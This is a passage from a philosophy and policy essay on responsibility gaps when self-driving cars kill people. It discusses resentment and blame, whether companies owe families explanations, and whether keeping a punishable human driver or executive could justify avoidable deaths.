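The families may also want to know whether their anger is justified. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) traces much of the debate about responsibility gaps to an older disagreement about blame. On the traditional view, whether someone is responsible depends on facts such as how much they knew and controlled, and we should blame them only if those facts make them responsible. In 1962 the philosopher Peter Strawson started instead from resentment, gratitude and the other feelings people have about how others treat them. Many philosophers read him as saying that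 to be responsible is to be someone towards whom such feelings are appropriate. Oimann and Tollon place Danaher and Kraaijeveld on the traditional side, and found nobody who combined Strawson's view with a belief in responsibility gaps.

If Strawson is right, resentment is more than an impulse to be controlled. When a widow resents the drunk driver who killed her husband, she treats the driver as someone who owed her husband more care. If the authorities treated her anger as a problem to manage, she could reasonably feel that they were not taking his death seriously.

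Public resentment alone doesn't show that courts should punish someone. Oimann and Tollon point out that small children would not become morally responsible just because most people started to blame them. Philosophers who follow Strawson usually answer that resentment must also be appropriate to its target. It is appropriate toward a driver who showed contempt for other people's safety, but not toward a company that took every reasonable precaution.

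Oimann and Tollon do not take sides on whether gaps exist. They suggest three ways to treat people's apparent wish to punish robots: dismiss it as a mistake, accept that it is real but may mislead us, or explain it some other way. The third could be especially useful to lawmakers, because if some of what looks like a wish for retribution is really a wish for recognition or an explanation, the state could satisfy it without punishing anyone.

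Philosophers distinguish accountability, which makes someone a fair target for blame, from answerability, which is a duty to give reasons. A company that took care may not deserve blame for a death, but it can still explain why it put the car on the road, what it knew about the risk and what it has changed since. It chose to run the service and profits from it, so it is reasonable to expect that explanation, and the family should not have to sue for it.

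It also matters who gives the explanation. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), Kiener asks whether someone could take responsibility for harm by an AI system simply by saying so afterwards. *Responsibility Gaps* raises the difficulty that a new chief executive who had no part in what happened may be unable to apologise sincerely. The family would probably get more from an explanation by the person who approved the launch.

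Some victims will still be unable to make sense of what happened to them. Philosophers call this "hermeneutic harm", a second injury that comes from trying to come to terms with the first. Tollon and Sasha Smit wrote a 2026 paper about it. An explanation may help, but neither an explanation nor a conviction can guarantee that a victim's family will find peace.

### How many avoidable deaths could justify keeping a punishable driver

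Here is what keeping human drivers would cost the region in the example, if deaths and convictions fell in line with the amount of human driving:

| Who drives | Deaths a year | Avoidable deaths | Deaths with a driver to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Humans and machines, half each | 75 | 25 | 20 |
| Machines only | 50 | 0 | 0 |

It is hard to justify even one avoidable death just so that there is someone to punish. Retributivists have no reason to preserve wrongdoing so that courts can punish it, and Königs thinks one life outweighs the message sent by having someone responsible. Robinson and Darley's argument could justify keeping human drivers only if the loss of respect for the law caused more than 50 deaths a year. This seems very unlikely in a region where people already accept that most road deaths lead to no conviction.

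A family could object that saving 50 strangers does not make up for the death of a relative who would have lived under human driving. But more families could make the same objection to human driving, which kills people who would have survived under the automated system. Families who object deserve an answer, but their objection is a poor reason to let more people die.

Requiring a driver who can be punished might still be justified, despite some additional deaths, if the public would not accept automation otherwise. Suppose the law required a human supervisor in every automated car for the first year, mainly so that there would be someone to punish after a crash. If there were only enough supervisors to automate half of the driving, the rule would lead to 25 additional deaths. A two-year ban after a public backlash would lead to 100. The rule would therefore save lives only if it reduced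 the chance of such a ban by more than 25 percentage points. The Uber crash gives little reason to expect this, because public confidence fell even though there was a safety driver to blame. The supervisors could also be blamed for crashes they had no real chance of preventing.

A law could make an executive punishable for every death, even without fault, and it would not require any human driving. In the invented results of the proposed experiment, having a punishable executive raised acceptance from 44% to 50% for the system that causes 50 deaths. In a close vote, those six points could decide whether the region adopted the system and saved 50 lives a year. Someone who counted only lives might therefore support the law even though it would punish innocent people.

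Retributivists would reject punishing executives who had done nothing wrong, because they think only the guilty deserve punishment. The policy could also fail to achieve its aim if companies stayed away or the public realised that the law was producing scapegoats. Lawmakers should first try measures that don't punish anyone innocent, such as independent investigations, requiring executives to answer to families in public, and real penalties for companies that hide or ignore dangers. If these all failed, lawmakers would have to weigh 50 lives a year against an injustice to a few executives. A fine that an executive had freely agreed to risk might be justified, but prison for someone innocent would be much harder to defend.
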